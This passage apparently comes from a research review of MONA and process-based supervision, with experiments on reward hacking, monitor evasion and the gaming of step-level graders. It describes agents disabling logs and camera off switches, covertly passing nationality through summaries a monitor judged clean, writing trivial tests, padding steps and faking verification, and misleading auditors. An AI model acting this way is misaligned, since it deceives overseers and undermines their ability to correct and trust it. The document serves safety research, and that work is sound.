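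If the overseer gave both options the same approval, 0.6, training would not push the agent toward either one, and it would go on switching the log off in about 10% of attempts. Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, raised this problem in a 2025 interview with David Lindner, another of MONA's developers. Filan argued that if the first move of a hack earns the same grade as an honest move, much depends on what the model was already inclined to try. Lindner replied that he does not expect the grades to be equal, because moves that prepare a hack usually look odd for the task, and an overseer who merely finds them odd will mark them down a little. That seems plausible for switching off a log, but less so for a move that resembles ordinary housekeeping, such as running a slow test suite in the background.

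Even a consistent mark-down has a limited effect on rare behaviour, because the push shrinks with p. Once the agent switches the log off in only 1% of attempts, the sceptical overseer's push has weakened from −0.018 to about −0.002. Approval would therefore make the behaviour uncommon fairly quickly but take much longer to eliminate it.

The last row of the table shows that MONA changes what the agent has to influence. An agent that can persuade the overseer to grade switching off the log at 0.8 will learn to do so, and MONA does not prevent this.

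### What the theorem covers

Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this argument with a causal influence diagram. This is a graph with points for the agent's decision, the states of the world and the rewards, and arrows from each point to whatever it directly affects. Training adjusts the decision to increase only some of the rewards. The proof uses a criterion from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, under which an agent has an incentive to control something exactly when a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to a reward that the decision is trained to increase.

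Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an action aᵢ affects the current state, which affects the next state, and so on to any later state sⱼ and its reward rⱼ:

aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ.

All of those rewards count, so the agent has an incentive to control every state and reward from the current step to the end of the task. Under MONA, later rewards do not count towards the current action, and no arrow in the diagram leads from them to anything that does count. Theorem 3.1 therefore holds that a MONA agent taking an action has an incentive to control its current state, reward and approval, but not any later state or reward.

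The agent therefore gains nothing now from arranging what a reviewer will be able to see at step 5. It still has an incentive to influence whoever is currently grading it, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem also covers only what training rewards, and a model might evade oversight to pursue a goal that training never rewarded.

The proof is short because most of its assumptions are built into the diagram, so it applies to a real training set-up only if the set-up matches the diagram. If the overseer waits until step 5 to grade step 1, the diagram gains an arrow from a later state to the approval for step 1. This completes a path from the system's action at step 1, through the later state, to that approval, so the system again has an incentive to control the later state.

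Shah would accept a small departure of this kind for an agent that operates a computer. He would let the overseer see the screen that appears immediately after an action, since this seems safe and would prevent silly mistakes such as approving a click on the wrong link. By the same criterion, the agent would then have a reason to control that next screen, but nothing beyond it.

### Karnofsky's protocol

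Karnofsky's *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022) drew heavily on conversations with Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Carl Shulman. Shah has confirmed that MONA is the same idea as Byrnes's reconstruction of Karnofsky's proposal. In that version, a system thinks in isolation and proposes a step, people audit a sample of the proposals before anyone carries them out, and each audit trains only the thinking since the previous step. The system may consult a saved copy of the internet while it thinks, and the auditors may compare its proposal with alternatives produced by rerunning the same period of thinking several times.

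The update treats everything before that period as fixed, which has the same effect as deleting the bracketed terms from the ordinary objective. A proposal to switch off the log might make every later proposal look better, but the audits of those later proposals can't reinforce the proposal to switch it off.

Auditing only a sample slows learning without changing its direction. If people audit one proposal in 50, the sceptical overseer's push of −0.018 becomes −0.00036 per proposal on average. The sample has to be unpredictable, because a system that could tell which proposals people would audit might learn to behave well only in those.

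Karnofsky's protocol is stricter than MONA about training signals, since it allows only those from audits. MONA also allows an immediate reward, so a MONA agent can learn from a passing test suite in the step that runs it, whereas Karnofsky's protocol would not use the test result for training.

Byrnes illustrates the outlook this training favours with an imaginary employee. Before sending each email, the employee is convinced that the world will end when they press Send, and that their boss will then judge them only on whether the email seemed a good idea. Even ordinary employees who care little about a project care somewhat about next week's meeting with the boss. This employee cares about an email's effects only to the extent that the boss could foresee them and have an opinion about them, and so would see no point in deleting a record that the boss plans to check next month.

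The system must be isolated while it thinks, because a good audit would otherwise strengthen any actions it took on the world along with its thoughts. Byrnes considers whether a system might break out of its sealed environment slightly, without any particular plan, earn a better grade as a result, and grow bolder over time, but finds this far-fetched, or at least preventable with ordinary computer security. That now looks optimistic, because supposedly isolated agents found a way to exchange messages in OpenAI's July 2026 incident. The protocol would need much better isolation than those agents had.

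### How long is a step?

The protection works only when an action and the reward it leads to fall in different steps. Suppose the agent switches off the log and runs the tests in a single step. The test result then counts towards that step's immediate reward, so switching off the log gains 0.3 in reward and loses 0.2 in the sceptical overseer's approval, a net gain of 0.1. If one step covered the entire task, MONA would offer no protection against hacks that unfold during the task.

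Most settings have a natural unit of action, such as one turn of a conversation or one request to a website. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to use the largest unit they can evaluate accurately, while keeping it well short of the length the agent would need to do unacceptable harm. They argue that people can judge a single action more reliably than a long sequence. A single action also gives the agent fewer ways to tamper with the evaluation and less opportunity to lead its overseers into situations nobody has seen before.

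Very short steps limit an agent's ability to discover better strategies. Shah suggests that a step for an agent that uses a computer could contain perhaps 100 small actions, such as button clicks. Lindner told Filan that developers might let a research agent work for an hour and judge whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and scoring the result. To choose the length, he would study what harm the model could do in a given time and test how well overseers perform with steps of different lengths.

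An hour may already be too long a step for an agent that can run thousands of commands in that time, and the safe length presumably shrinks as agents become more capable. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the need for short steps may severely constrain strongly superhuman systems, and that nobody knows how severely. By contrast, the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is already close to MONA, as Lindner pointed out, because it generally optimises one response at a time.

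Designers can also keep the step short and let the agent learn from a few steps of real rewards before the overseer's forecast takes over. With a horizon of M further steps, the objective becomes

E[rᴵ at step i + γ × (rᴵ at step i+1) + … + γᴹ × (rᴵ at step i+M)] + rᴬ at step i+M+1.

When M is zero, the agent is trained only on the current reward and a forecast, much as in MONA. When M covers the rest of the task, the agent learns by ordinary reinforcement learning. If the agent chooses at step 1 whether to log and the tests run at step 5, the test result affects how that choice is trained only when M is at least 4.

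The M-step objective gives a reward ten steps away no direct weight, while a small discount factor only reduces its weight. With γ at 0.5, that reward still counts for about 0.1% of its value, which could matter if the reward were large enough.

Rewards beyond the limit can still influence the agent's choices indirectly. Suppose M is 2. The choice at step 1 then depends on rewards up to step 3, but rewards up to step 5 have shaped how the agent behaves at step 3. These later rewards therefore affect which choices at step 1 lead to high reward. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be less harmful than optimising for the whole task, although they find the effects hard to predict.

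Changing the horizon also doesn't trade safety against performance in a precise way. In their gridworld experiment, a longer horizon tended to improve performance and also made hacking more likely. But they also construct a simple decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns the maximum total of 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The first agent happens to choose the path with the highest total, and looking one step further leads the second agent away from it.

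### Where approval comes from

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce the overseer's forecast, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The last column of the table shows how each applies to the choice about the log.

| Source of approval | What happens | When switching off the log earns extra approval |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of the overseer's own plan | The overseer predicts how it would finish the task itself from this point | If the overseer thinks this would help it to finish |
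| Forecast of the step's value | The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next | If the overseer sees a good reason for it |
| A stronger forecaster | The overseer asks a prediction market or a research team | If the forecasters expect a higher score and the overseer doesn't learn why |
| The overseer's trial run | The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the score | If it leads the overseer to complete a hack without noticing |
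| The agent's trial run | The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer grades the consequences | If the evasion works in the simulator |
| The real result | The agent finishes the task in reality, and the overseer calculates approval from the final reward | Whenever it raises the final reward |

The forecast of the overseer's own plan is very safe but restrictive, because the overseer must be able to complete any plan it approves. Judging a plan is usually easier than devising and carrying it out. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect that a forecast of the step's value will often be the right choice, and used it in their main experiments.

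Trial runs replace the overseer's opinion with a measured score, which includes benefits that nobody has understood. In one MONA experiment, the researchers let a frozen copy of a model finish the task and used the resulting score as approval. Multi-step hacking came back because the agent learned to nudge the frozen model into completing the hack. If the agent itself carries out the trial run in a perfect simulator, its incentives are much the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning. An imperfect simulator can be somewhat safer, since an agent has no reason to exploit features that the simulator lacks. For example, if the simulator contained no reviewer, the agent would gain nothing there by switching off the log.

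A little algebra shows why safety falls as approval comes to depend on results. Let approval be a blend that gives weight λ to the expected final reward and 1 − λ to the sceptical overseer's opinion. The advantage of switching off the log is then

(1 − λ)(0.5 − 0.7) + λ(0.9 − 0.6) = 0.5λ − 0.2.

The push is negative when λ is below 0.4 and positive above it. So in this example, the overseer's doubts lead training to discourage the agent from switching off the log until results make up two fifths of the grade. Beyond that point, training teaches the agent to switch it off. At λ = 1 the push is +0.027, the same as under ordinary training. The threshold would be lower if evasion improved the results more or the overseer objected less.

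Results can affect the grade through the overseer's forecasts, even if the overseer never observes them. An overseer who could forecast the final reward perfectly would give 0.6 to leaving the log on and 0.9 to switching it off, which would reproduce ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the future reward that the best possible policy would earn, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for the whole task. They offer this as proof that MONA can, in principle, perform as well as ordinary reinforcement learning. But the policy is optimal for the reward as the designers wrote it, so if evading the reviewer is the best way to earn that reward, an agent trained on this approval learns to evade the reviewer.

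They also prove that if approval equals the future reward an expert would earn by taking over after the step, the agent does at least as well as the expert. This kind of approval can be much safer because the overseer imagines the expert's future actions instead of the agent's, not because the forecast is more accurate. An honest programmer who took over the repair would use no forbidden shortcuts and would gain nothing from a disabled log, so both options would earn the same approval.

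Better forecasting can therefore make oversight worse. Filan located the danger in a middle range of knowledge, where the overseer correctly expects a step to raise the score but can't see how. An overseer who doesn't foresee the higher score has no reason to favour the step, and one who sees that the score will rise through misconduct can mark the step down. Lindner thought the middle case unlikely for a person who thinks a plan through, but he accepted that it could happen with a prediction market. A few traders might work out that the hack will succeed and bet accordingly, and the overseer would learn from the price only that the step looks promising.

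Filan's own example was an agent that sets up another optimiser, such as a computer program or a company, and gives it a sensible-looking goal. The overseer can predict that the optimiser will achieve the goal, but not how. Lindner replied that an overseer who approves this is in effect using the grade to reward the outcome in advance. He said designers have to avoid this, but he had no general method for doing so.

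An overseer's experience could create the same problem. Suppose a maintainer has graded thousands of steps and noticed that repairs tend to succeed when the log is off, without knowing why. The maintainer might start to give higher grades to turning the log off, while still obeying the rule never to look at the result of the step being graded. An automatic overseer could learn such patterns much faster if its developers trained it on past results, and Farquhar and colleagues rule out deriving step scores from outcomes. Shah raised a related objection when a reader suggested that a trusted, weaker model make the decisions with advice from a stronger one. He argued that if developers also train the weaker model to succeed at the task, it will learn to accept all of the stronger model's advice and will no longer constrain that model.

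This leaves designers with a difficult choice, because the obvious way to improve a forecaster is to check its forecasts against what happened. Farquhar and colleagues left open which kind of approval best balances safety and creativity in realistic settings, deferring that question to later work. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, made a small first attempt to answer it in a gridworld. Approval from a learned model led to no observed hacking but also little useful behaviour.

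## Does it prevent reward hacking in experiments?

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in two small language-model tasks and in a gridworld, a simulated board of squares on which an agent moves. In all three, ordinary reinforcement learning produced multi-step reward hacking and MONA did not.

Each language-model task has two steps, which are graded separately. Both methods start from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and use the same grades. For MONA, the researchers split every attempt into one-step episodes before updating the model, so the grade for the second step never counts towards the first.

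### An agent that writes its own tests

In the coding task, the agent reads a short programming problem and writes ten tests for it. It then writes a program, and its score depends on how many of those tests the program passes. This imitates a situation where developers can't check a system's work and rely on the system to define success. The problems are simple, such as deciding whether a triangle has two equal sides, and each comes with 10 to 20 better tests that give the program's true score.

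A frozen copy of Gemini (one that does not learn during the experiment) grades the agent's tests for validity and correctness. Its instructions don't mention whether the tests cover the whole problem. The agent can exploit this by writing ten correct tests that almost any program would pass.

The grade for the tests also counts for only a tenth as much as the grade for the program. Suppose thorough tests earn the full 0.1 and the agent's program passes 70% of them, while trivial tests earn 0.06 and the program passes them all. The totals are

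thorough tests: 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8

trivial tests: 0.06 + 1 = 1.06.

Ordinary training follows the total rewards, so it favours trivial tests. Under MONA, the choice of tests depends only on the reward for the tests themselves, which is 0.1 for thorough tests and 0.06 for trivial ones, so training favours thorough tests. The one-tenth weight on the tests comes from the experiment, but the other numbers are invented. A heavier weight might have improved the ordinary agent's behaviour, but a developer who hadn't noticed the loophole would have had no particular reason to choose one.

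The researchers ran each method with ten random seeds. After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents wrote better programs, but the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower. For a function that capitalises the first and last letters of each word, the ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences. By about step 500, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, its tests all used a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged, while the MONA agent's program sorted it.

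The ordinary agent ended up scoring higher than MONA's agent on its own tests but lower on the hidden ones. Agents under both methods tried multi-step hacks during training, so MONA didn't succeed just because its agent never came across one.

Filan's worry about hacks that earn the same grade as honest work applies here, because trivial tests can be just as correct as thorough ones and are easier to write. Lindner thought the grader probably gave fuller tests slightly higher grades, although its instructions didn't call for this, and that this was probably the main reason the MONA agent wrote them. The researchers never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone. The ordinary agent wrote trivial tests despite having the same grader, so the slight preference for fuller tests worked only when later rewards could not outweigh it.

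The agent's starting point was also artificial. Gemini was already so good at such problems that training had little room to improve it, so the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. They believe this subtly changed what it tried during training. In early versions of the task, the model had so little tendency to hack that both methods produced well-behaved agents.

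MONA does not prevent single-step hacks, such as writing a program that only recognises the test inputs. Lindner said that this sometimes happened with MONA and more often with ordinary training, and that a penalty on long programs limited it.

### A loan decision that should ignore nationality

The loan task adds a monitor, which brings it closer to the evasion of oversight that worries proponents of process-based supervision. The agent summarises an invented loan application, then accepts or rejects it using only the summary. It is supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality. The monitor, a frozen copy of Gemini, reads the summary and deducts up to 1 point if it mentions or alludes to nationality.

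The researchers built the data so that ignoring nationality would be costly. They first labelled each application "accept" or "reject" according to whether the applicant's income exceeded expenses. They then reversed a random 30% of the labels, and finally assigned each applicant a nationality to match the label. Cash flow therefore predicts the right decision 70% of the time, and nationality predicts it 100% of the time. A right decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most

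0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4,

while an agent that uses it can reach 1. Openly mentioning nationality would not pay, because the gain of 0.6 is smaller than the deduction for an explicit mention, which is at least 0.7. Getting the information past the monitor would pay.

In five runs of each method, the monitor deducted almost nothing. The MONA agents' decisions scored about 0.4, roughly the best possible without using nationality. The ordinary agents scored higher, which they could have done only by using nationality. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores hardly moved. Ordinary training had taught the agent to pass nationality to itself through summaries that the monitor judged clean.

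This result is the best evidence that grading each step does not prevent reward hacking when rewards from later steps are also used to train earlier ones. The first step had its own grader, which checked for the behaviour the designers wanted to prevent, but the agent still learned from the second step's reward to get round that grader.

In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still conveyed nationality covertly, although mentioning it openly would have earned more. Farquhar and colleagues think Gemini was already disinclined to mention nationality and that this shaped what it tried. So the penalty apparently did not teach the agent concealment. The reward for right decisions taught it to use nationality, and its earlier habits probably led it to do so covertly. A developer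 therefore could not have prevented the concealment by dropping the penalty.

The researchers also checked whether the hack needed both steps by giving the agent's summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini and comparing its decisions with the agent's. Early in ordinary training, the copy scored nearly as well as the agent, so the hack worked on a reader with no special training. Later the agent did much better, which suggests that it had learned to coordinate how it wrote and read the summaries. MONA removes the reward for both versions of the hack.

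But MONA still rewards the agent for using nationality in the second step. If a summary happened to reveal the applicant's nationality, training would teach the agent to use it. Filan asked why this had not happened, since almost any detail of an application might affect the wording of a summary. Lindner guessed that the training was too weak or the model too poor at detecting such clues. He thought stronger training might still cause this, particularly because the applicant's nationality had only two possible values, Welsh or English.

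Nothing rewarded the MONA agent for putting useful facts in its summary. Lindner said the team was surprised that it did so well anyway. The applications were short and the summaries had no tight length limit, so the agent could repeat nearly everything that mattered. He would expect MONA to perform worse with long documents and short summaries, unless the overseer also graded whether the summary was complete.

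### A camera that the agent can block

The gridworld, based on a 2015 proposal by Stuart Armstrong, allows longer plans. An agent on a four-by-four board earns 1 point for each of two boxes it pushes into a hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's line of sight with a box, it can score twice. Each move subtracts 0.01 points and an episode lasts at most 50 moves, so the second point far outweighs the penalty for the extra moves.

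Most moves earn no points, so MONA needs a separate source of approval here. The researchers calculated approval from a policy that solves the task as intended. A move earns high approval if it leaves that policy in a good position. Blocking the camera brings no extra approval, because that policy would not then push in a second box.

With this approval, the MONA agent pushed in one box and did not tamper with the camera. When the researchers counted rewards from further in the future, agents began to block the camera, at first only from starting positions where the hack took few moves.

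Real overseers make mistakes, so the researchers also added random errors to the approval. With large errors, an agent trained one step at a time often failed at the task, but agents with a somewhat longer horizon could still complete it without hacking. Lindner put the workable range very roughly at 5 to 15 moves. Agents trained without any approval needed a longer horizon to achieve anything, but they avoided hacking better than agents with very noisy approval did.

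Lindner acknowledged that random errors are a mild test. They are unlikely to favour the same preparatory move repeatedly, but a human overseer with a mistaken rule of thumb might.

The safe horizon also depends on how complicated the hack is. In a variant with four translucent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. When it needed more boxes, the horizon could be longer before hacking appeared. Outside a toy world, a developer won't usually know how many steps the easiest hack takes, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservative estimate.

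One gridworld experiment is relevant to whether developers could reverse corrigibility erosion. The researchers began MONA training with a neural network that always blocked the camera. It stopped doing so and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as a new network needed. MONA can reduce hacking by steering an agent away from discovering a hack, or by not rewarding a hack the agent has already discovered. Only the second could have helped here, because the network started with the hack. However, the experiment used ideal approval, so developers could not expect the same recovery if their overseer had already come to approve of the hack.

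### Approval from a frozen model

Multi-step hacking returned in the loan task when approval was based on a frozen model's trial runs instead of the grader's opinion of each summary. The frozen model read the summary and made the loan decision, and the score for that decision served as the approval.

When the researchers changed an applicant's nationality, the decisions changed too, so the agent had learned to write summaries that did not state the nationality but still led the frozen model to take it into account. The frozen model was not updated during training, so it could not have adapted to the agent.

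This failure is easy to reproduce by accident. Several automatic methods score a reasoning step by having a model finish the solution from that step and recording how often it succeeds. A developer who combined these scores with one-step training could believe the system was protected while still rewarding multi-step hacks.

### An overseer that has to learn

Developers won't normally have a policy that already solves the task to calculate approval from, so Heath, an independent researcher, tried using a learned overseer to give approval in the gridworld. One simple classifier estimated how likely a move was to lead to the intended behaviour, and a second estimated how likely it was to lead to hacking. Approval was the difference between the two estimates.

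| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour | Approximate training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | 1,000,000 |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | 1,000,000 |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% | 1,500 |

The first two rows come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released. Heath did not retrain those agents, so the figures confirm what the original data contain but do not independently replicate the result.

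The fall from 99.9% to 11.9% may be weak evidence about learned overseers, because the agent in the last row had less than a five-hundredth of the training. Heath attributes its poor performance mainly to the short training and points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The pilot runs lasted from 768 to 3,072 steps, mostly with a single random seed. With longer training, the agent might have become competent and either behaved as intended or blocked the camera.

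Another weakness of the design is that someone must supply labelled examples of hacking to train the classifier that recognises it. That is easy in a gridworld, where a program can count the boxes in the hole. But MONA is attractive mainly because it should work when nobody can recognise the hack, and developers would then have no such labels.

### Larger and more realistic agents

Farquhar and colleagues designed their environments to bring out multi-step hacking, so the results don't indicate how often it arises in ordinary development. Hacking never took hold in one environment, where two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various forms of coordination and earned more when they did, but they always drifted back to competitive bidding, as they did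 under MONA. The researchers blame difficulties with the training set-up. Because no lasting collusion developed, the experiment could not test whether MONA prevents it.

A multi-step hack needs at least two steps, and the longer plans occurred only in a toy world. Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped for realistic demonstrations but had not achieved them. The team's early language-model agents seldom tried sensible strategies, so training had little to reinforce. He also accepted the criticism that nobody would build a coding agent the way the experiment did. By June 2025 he expected realistic versions to be much easier, because models and training methods had improved.

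Some newer research studies larger agents, but with defences other than MONA. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measures hacking in agents that use tools over several steps. On identical tasks, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with extensive reinforcement learning, hacked substantially more often than its sibling DeepSeek-V3. The study's defence was to harden the environment against exploits, so it doesn't show whether MONA would have helped.

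There is also recent evidence about hacks that MONA is not meant to stop. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers trained a chatbot on scores from a reward model, a learned grader of its replies. They first rewarded single replies and then trained over whole conversations with simulated users. In both cases, the reward model's scores kept rising while performance on a separate benchmark improved at first and then declined. Some of the same tricks also appeared in both, such as asking several questions at once. Training on single replies resembles MONA in its short horizon, but it did not stop the chatbot from exploiting the reward model.

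### Reward hacking is not a measure of corrigibility

None of the MONA experiments involved telling an agent to stop in the middle of a task, changing its instructions, or giving it a chance to resist retraining.

The gridworld comes closest to testing corrigibility, because its camera works as an automatic off switch that ends the episode once a box is in the hole. An agent that blocks the camera gains time to earn more, and the tax-repair agent has the same reason to move its tests out of the stop key's reach. But the gridworld agent never receives an order it could obey or refuse, and it learns only which move to make in each position. The loan task tests a different part of corrigibility, not deceiving one's overseers, although the overseer that missed the deception was an automatic monitor.

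An agent can avoid reward hacking and still resist correction. In the tax repair, an agent trained with MONA might never learn to run the tests in the background, but still keep working when the maintainer presses the stop key, because nobody pressed it during training. Another agent might reward hack by writing a program that just prints the totals the tests expect, yet stop as soon as anyone asks.

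A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could train two copies of the same agent with identical step grades, but let later rewards count towards earlier steps in only one of them. At each saved checkpoint, they could put both copies in situations that had not come up in training and interrupt a job, change its goal, or leave the agent a log it could switch off. They would also have to compare the two copies' capabilities, since an agent as weak as the one Heath trained might leave a stop key alone simply because it could not work out how to disable it.

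## Can step-level graders be gamed?

Under strict process-based supervision, an agent gets no reward for influencing later outcomes, but it still gets reward for impressing the overseer now. If some steps look better to the overseer than they are, training will tend to favour them.

Even an overseer who makes only honest mistakes creates this problem. Suppose a proposed step has a true usefulness v and the overseer gives it the grade v + e, where e is the overseer's error. If v and e are independent and normally distributed around zero, a step with grade g has an expected usefulness of

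g × variance of v ÷ (variance of v + variance of e).

When a grader's errors vary as much as the usefulness of the steps, half of a high grade is error on average, even if the model proposes steps at random. A model in training can also learn which features of a proposal lead graders to overrate it, and add more of them. An overseer who ignores results has to judge mainly by structure, as Ought acknowledges in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, and a model can learn to imitate good structure.

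### Persuading the auditors

Byrnes expects a system trained under Karnofsky's protocol to learn first to explain why each proposal is a good idea, which would help the auditors. The explanations would then become more elaborate and subtly manipulative, and eventually false wherever the auditors could not check them. For example, a system designing a cheaper laser sensor might propose buying a $225 safety standard, explaining that it is unsure about a legal limit. The auditors can judge whether the standard is relevant but not whether the system is really unsure. If claiming to be unsure improves the grade, training reinforces the claim whether or not it is true.

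In *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*, Karnofsky concedes that at worst process-based supervision reinforces doing things that look better to humans than they are. He considers this much less dangerous than what outcome rewards can reinforce. His essay *Success without dignity* contrasts a system trained to do what people think they want with one trained to do whatever leads to a seemingly good outcome. Outcome training can reward theft or disabling a monitor if nobody notices, whereas an audit rewards a proposal only for how good it looks to the auditor. Byrnes came to accept this reply, and he considers it much less bad for a system to mislead auditors about a proposal's merits than to manipulate them into helping it escape.

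A forum discussion, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, argues for more concern because training discourages the misrepresentations that raters catch and reinforces those they miss. Accidental misrepresentation can therefore develop into sophisticated deception. The strict rule does nothing to prevent this, because the misrepresentation and its grade belong to the same step. Byrnes also worries that a system will get better grades by predicting how the audit will go, and that this skill could carry over to other kinds of manipulation.

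Karnofsky may well be right about which habit is more likely to lead to catastrophe. But Soares and colleagues say a corrigible agent must not manipulate or deceive its programmers, so a system that has learned to mislead its auditors is already less corrigible, even if it never seeks power.

Byrnes and Karnofsky also disagreed about what an agent might do within a step. Byrnes imagines that the agent designing the laser sensor has unmonitored internet access. It breaks into a website, reads a paywalled textbook on manufacturing costs, and uses it to propose an excellent first step. The auditors see only the proposal and grade it highly, which reinforces the break-in. Karnofsky replied that developers could block the agent's browser access while it generates the alternatives that auditors compare. That would probably work, but it restricts what the agent can do before the audit rather than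 improving the audit. An auditor who read the agent's thinking might notice the break-in, though grading private reasoning has its own problems.

### Steps that change the oversight

Karnofsky's reply is harder to accept when the step under review would change how people supervise the system. In the earlier command log example, the sceptical overseer gave 0.7 to leaving the log on and 0.5 to switching it off. Suppose the 0.5 consists of 0.8 for a faster, tidier run minus 0.3 for the lost record. The agent would only have to partly persuade the overseer, perhaps by remarking, truthfully or not, that the server keeps its own records. If that reduced the deduction for the lost record from 0.3 to below 0.1, switching off the log would earn more than 0.7 and training would favour it, so making the step look better than it is would also weaken oversight.

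Strict supervision still helps somewhat, because it gives the agent no more reason to oversell turning off the log than to oversell a needless code cleanup. But overseers may tend to underrate safeguards, which slow work down and clutter it. Training would then more often exploit errors that favour removing them. The damage could also build up without the agent having any incentive to cause it, because once the log is off, later auditors know less and make larger errors, which makes later steps easier to oversell.

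A developer could avoid part of this problem by not letting the agent touch the log or the stop key. But then the agent couldn't repair them either, which rules out some of the active help that Soares and colleagues want from a corrigible system.

### Mathematics graders

Most documented cases of gaming involve model graders rather than human ones, and none involves a step that affects oversight. But they show how quickly a model can learn to exploit a grader's weaknesses during training.

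In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with GRPO, using a larger language model as the process reward model (PRM). The PRM judged each step of a solution and then gave a verdict on the whole. When the reward came only from that verdict, the PRM gave perfect scores within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero. The model had learned to attempt the assigned problem and then append an unrelated one that it could solve, for which the PRM gave full marks.

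A grader that judged only the final answer failed in the same way after about 400 training steps. The trick therefore works on learned graders in general, and judging each step did not protect against it.

Other reward formulas led to different tricks. One formula was

0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y,

where k is the number of steps the PRM marks correct, n is the total number of steps, and y is 1 if the verdict is favourable and 0 otherwise. The model began to split simple arithmetic into many small steps, which raised the fraction marked correct. A problem that it solved in 19 steps early in training took 39 steps later. If each version contained one wrong step, the longer one would earn only about 0.01 more. That sounds negligible, but GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within a group, so when every attempt receives the same verdict, such small differences determine the whole update.

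Another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps. A correct step in a 20-step solution then earned 0.05, while a whole solution written as one step could earn 1, so the model collapsed its solutions into a single step. With the same kind of PRM, the earlier formula had led the model to pad its solutions. In both cases, the model exploited the reward formula at least as much as the PRM's judgement.

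Strict process-based supervision would remove the reward for padding with extra steps, because the number of later steps would not affect the current step's grade, but a model could still append a solved problem within a step.

In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found a subtler form of gaming. They rewarded each solution with the product of a PRM's step scores. The PRM's scores rose rapidly while correctness stayed almost flat. This alone is weak evidence of gaming, because they measured it on problems chosen for their difficulty, and correctness stayed near zero under every training method they compared. Scores from a second PRM that was not used in training provide better evidence.

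| Training method | Score from the PRM used in training | Score from the second PRM | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of PRM scores | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.6% |

The first model seems to have learned the first PRM's peculiarities rather than how to reason better, since better reasoning should have raised its scores from the second PRM at least somewhat. In one example, it answered a geometry question in orderly, numbered steps and earned a high score despite a fundamental error.

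The harm to ordinary performance depended on the model. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the PRM products solved 31% of a set of school math problems, compared with 71% after training on results alone. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 92.0% and 92.3%. A developer who tried only the larger model would have seen little sign of trouble in its accuracy.

### Claims, critiques and rituals

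Graders that read prose can be fooled by simpler tricks. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly claimed to have met the grading criteria, even when the required derivation was missing. The model judge could still give such answers high scores. This resembles the persuasion that Byrnes predicts, although here the judge was a language model and graded whole answers.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two responses, write a critique and choose the better response. With only two options, a model can often choose correctly by luck. Even Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique in 26% of the cases where it chose correctly. So the researchers added a process reward for critiques that resembled those written by people.

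Late in longer training runs, the model began to repeat identical critiques and write excessively long answers. The process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. An earlier version of the process reward, which measured how many of the human critic's points the model had covered, taught it to make far too many points. The paper reports these observations without numbers, so they show that the problem occurs but not how large it is.

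An agent can also appear to check its work without really doing so. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) trained agents to repair software and operate a command line. They divided each job into stages and rewarded the agent for meeting each stage's conditions. Programs could check some conditions, but others needed a language model to judge them. One condition required repeated attempts to fix and retest the code, and the agent could pass the judge's check by running the same test command several times.

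The researchers measured the effect by training a 9-billion-parameter model with and without a rule that penalised such behaviour. Without the rule, the agent repeated commands 66.8% more often than the untrained model and solved 49.4% of the problems in a standard software-repair benchmark. With the rule, it almost never repeated itself in this way and solved 56.0%.

Gaming a step-level grader could affect corrigibility. If an overseer rewards an agent for confirming that the stop key works, the agent may learn to repeat the check several times and ignore a failure. The agent would then look careful in the record even though the key was still broken.

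### Repairs that leave results out

The simplest repairs are fixed rules that a program can check. Rahman and colleagues stopped their model from appending solved problems by requiring exactly one final answer with nothing after it. With these rules, a model trained with their best PRM averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for one trained with RLVR. So a grader with obvious loopholes can still be useful once designers close them.

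Another advantage of the rule against repeated commands is that it can only reduce the reward, so the agent can't earn points by making a show of obeying it. But designers must recognise a trick before they can write a rule against it. The agent may find a variation that the rule misses, and the rule may also punish honest behaviour, such as rerunning a test that sometimes fails at random.

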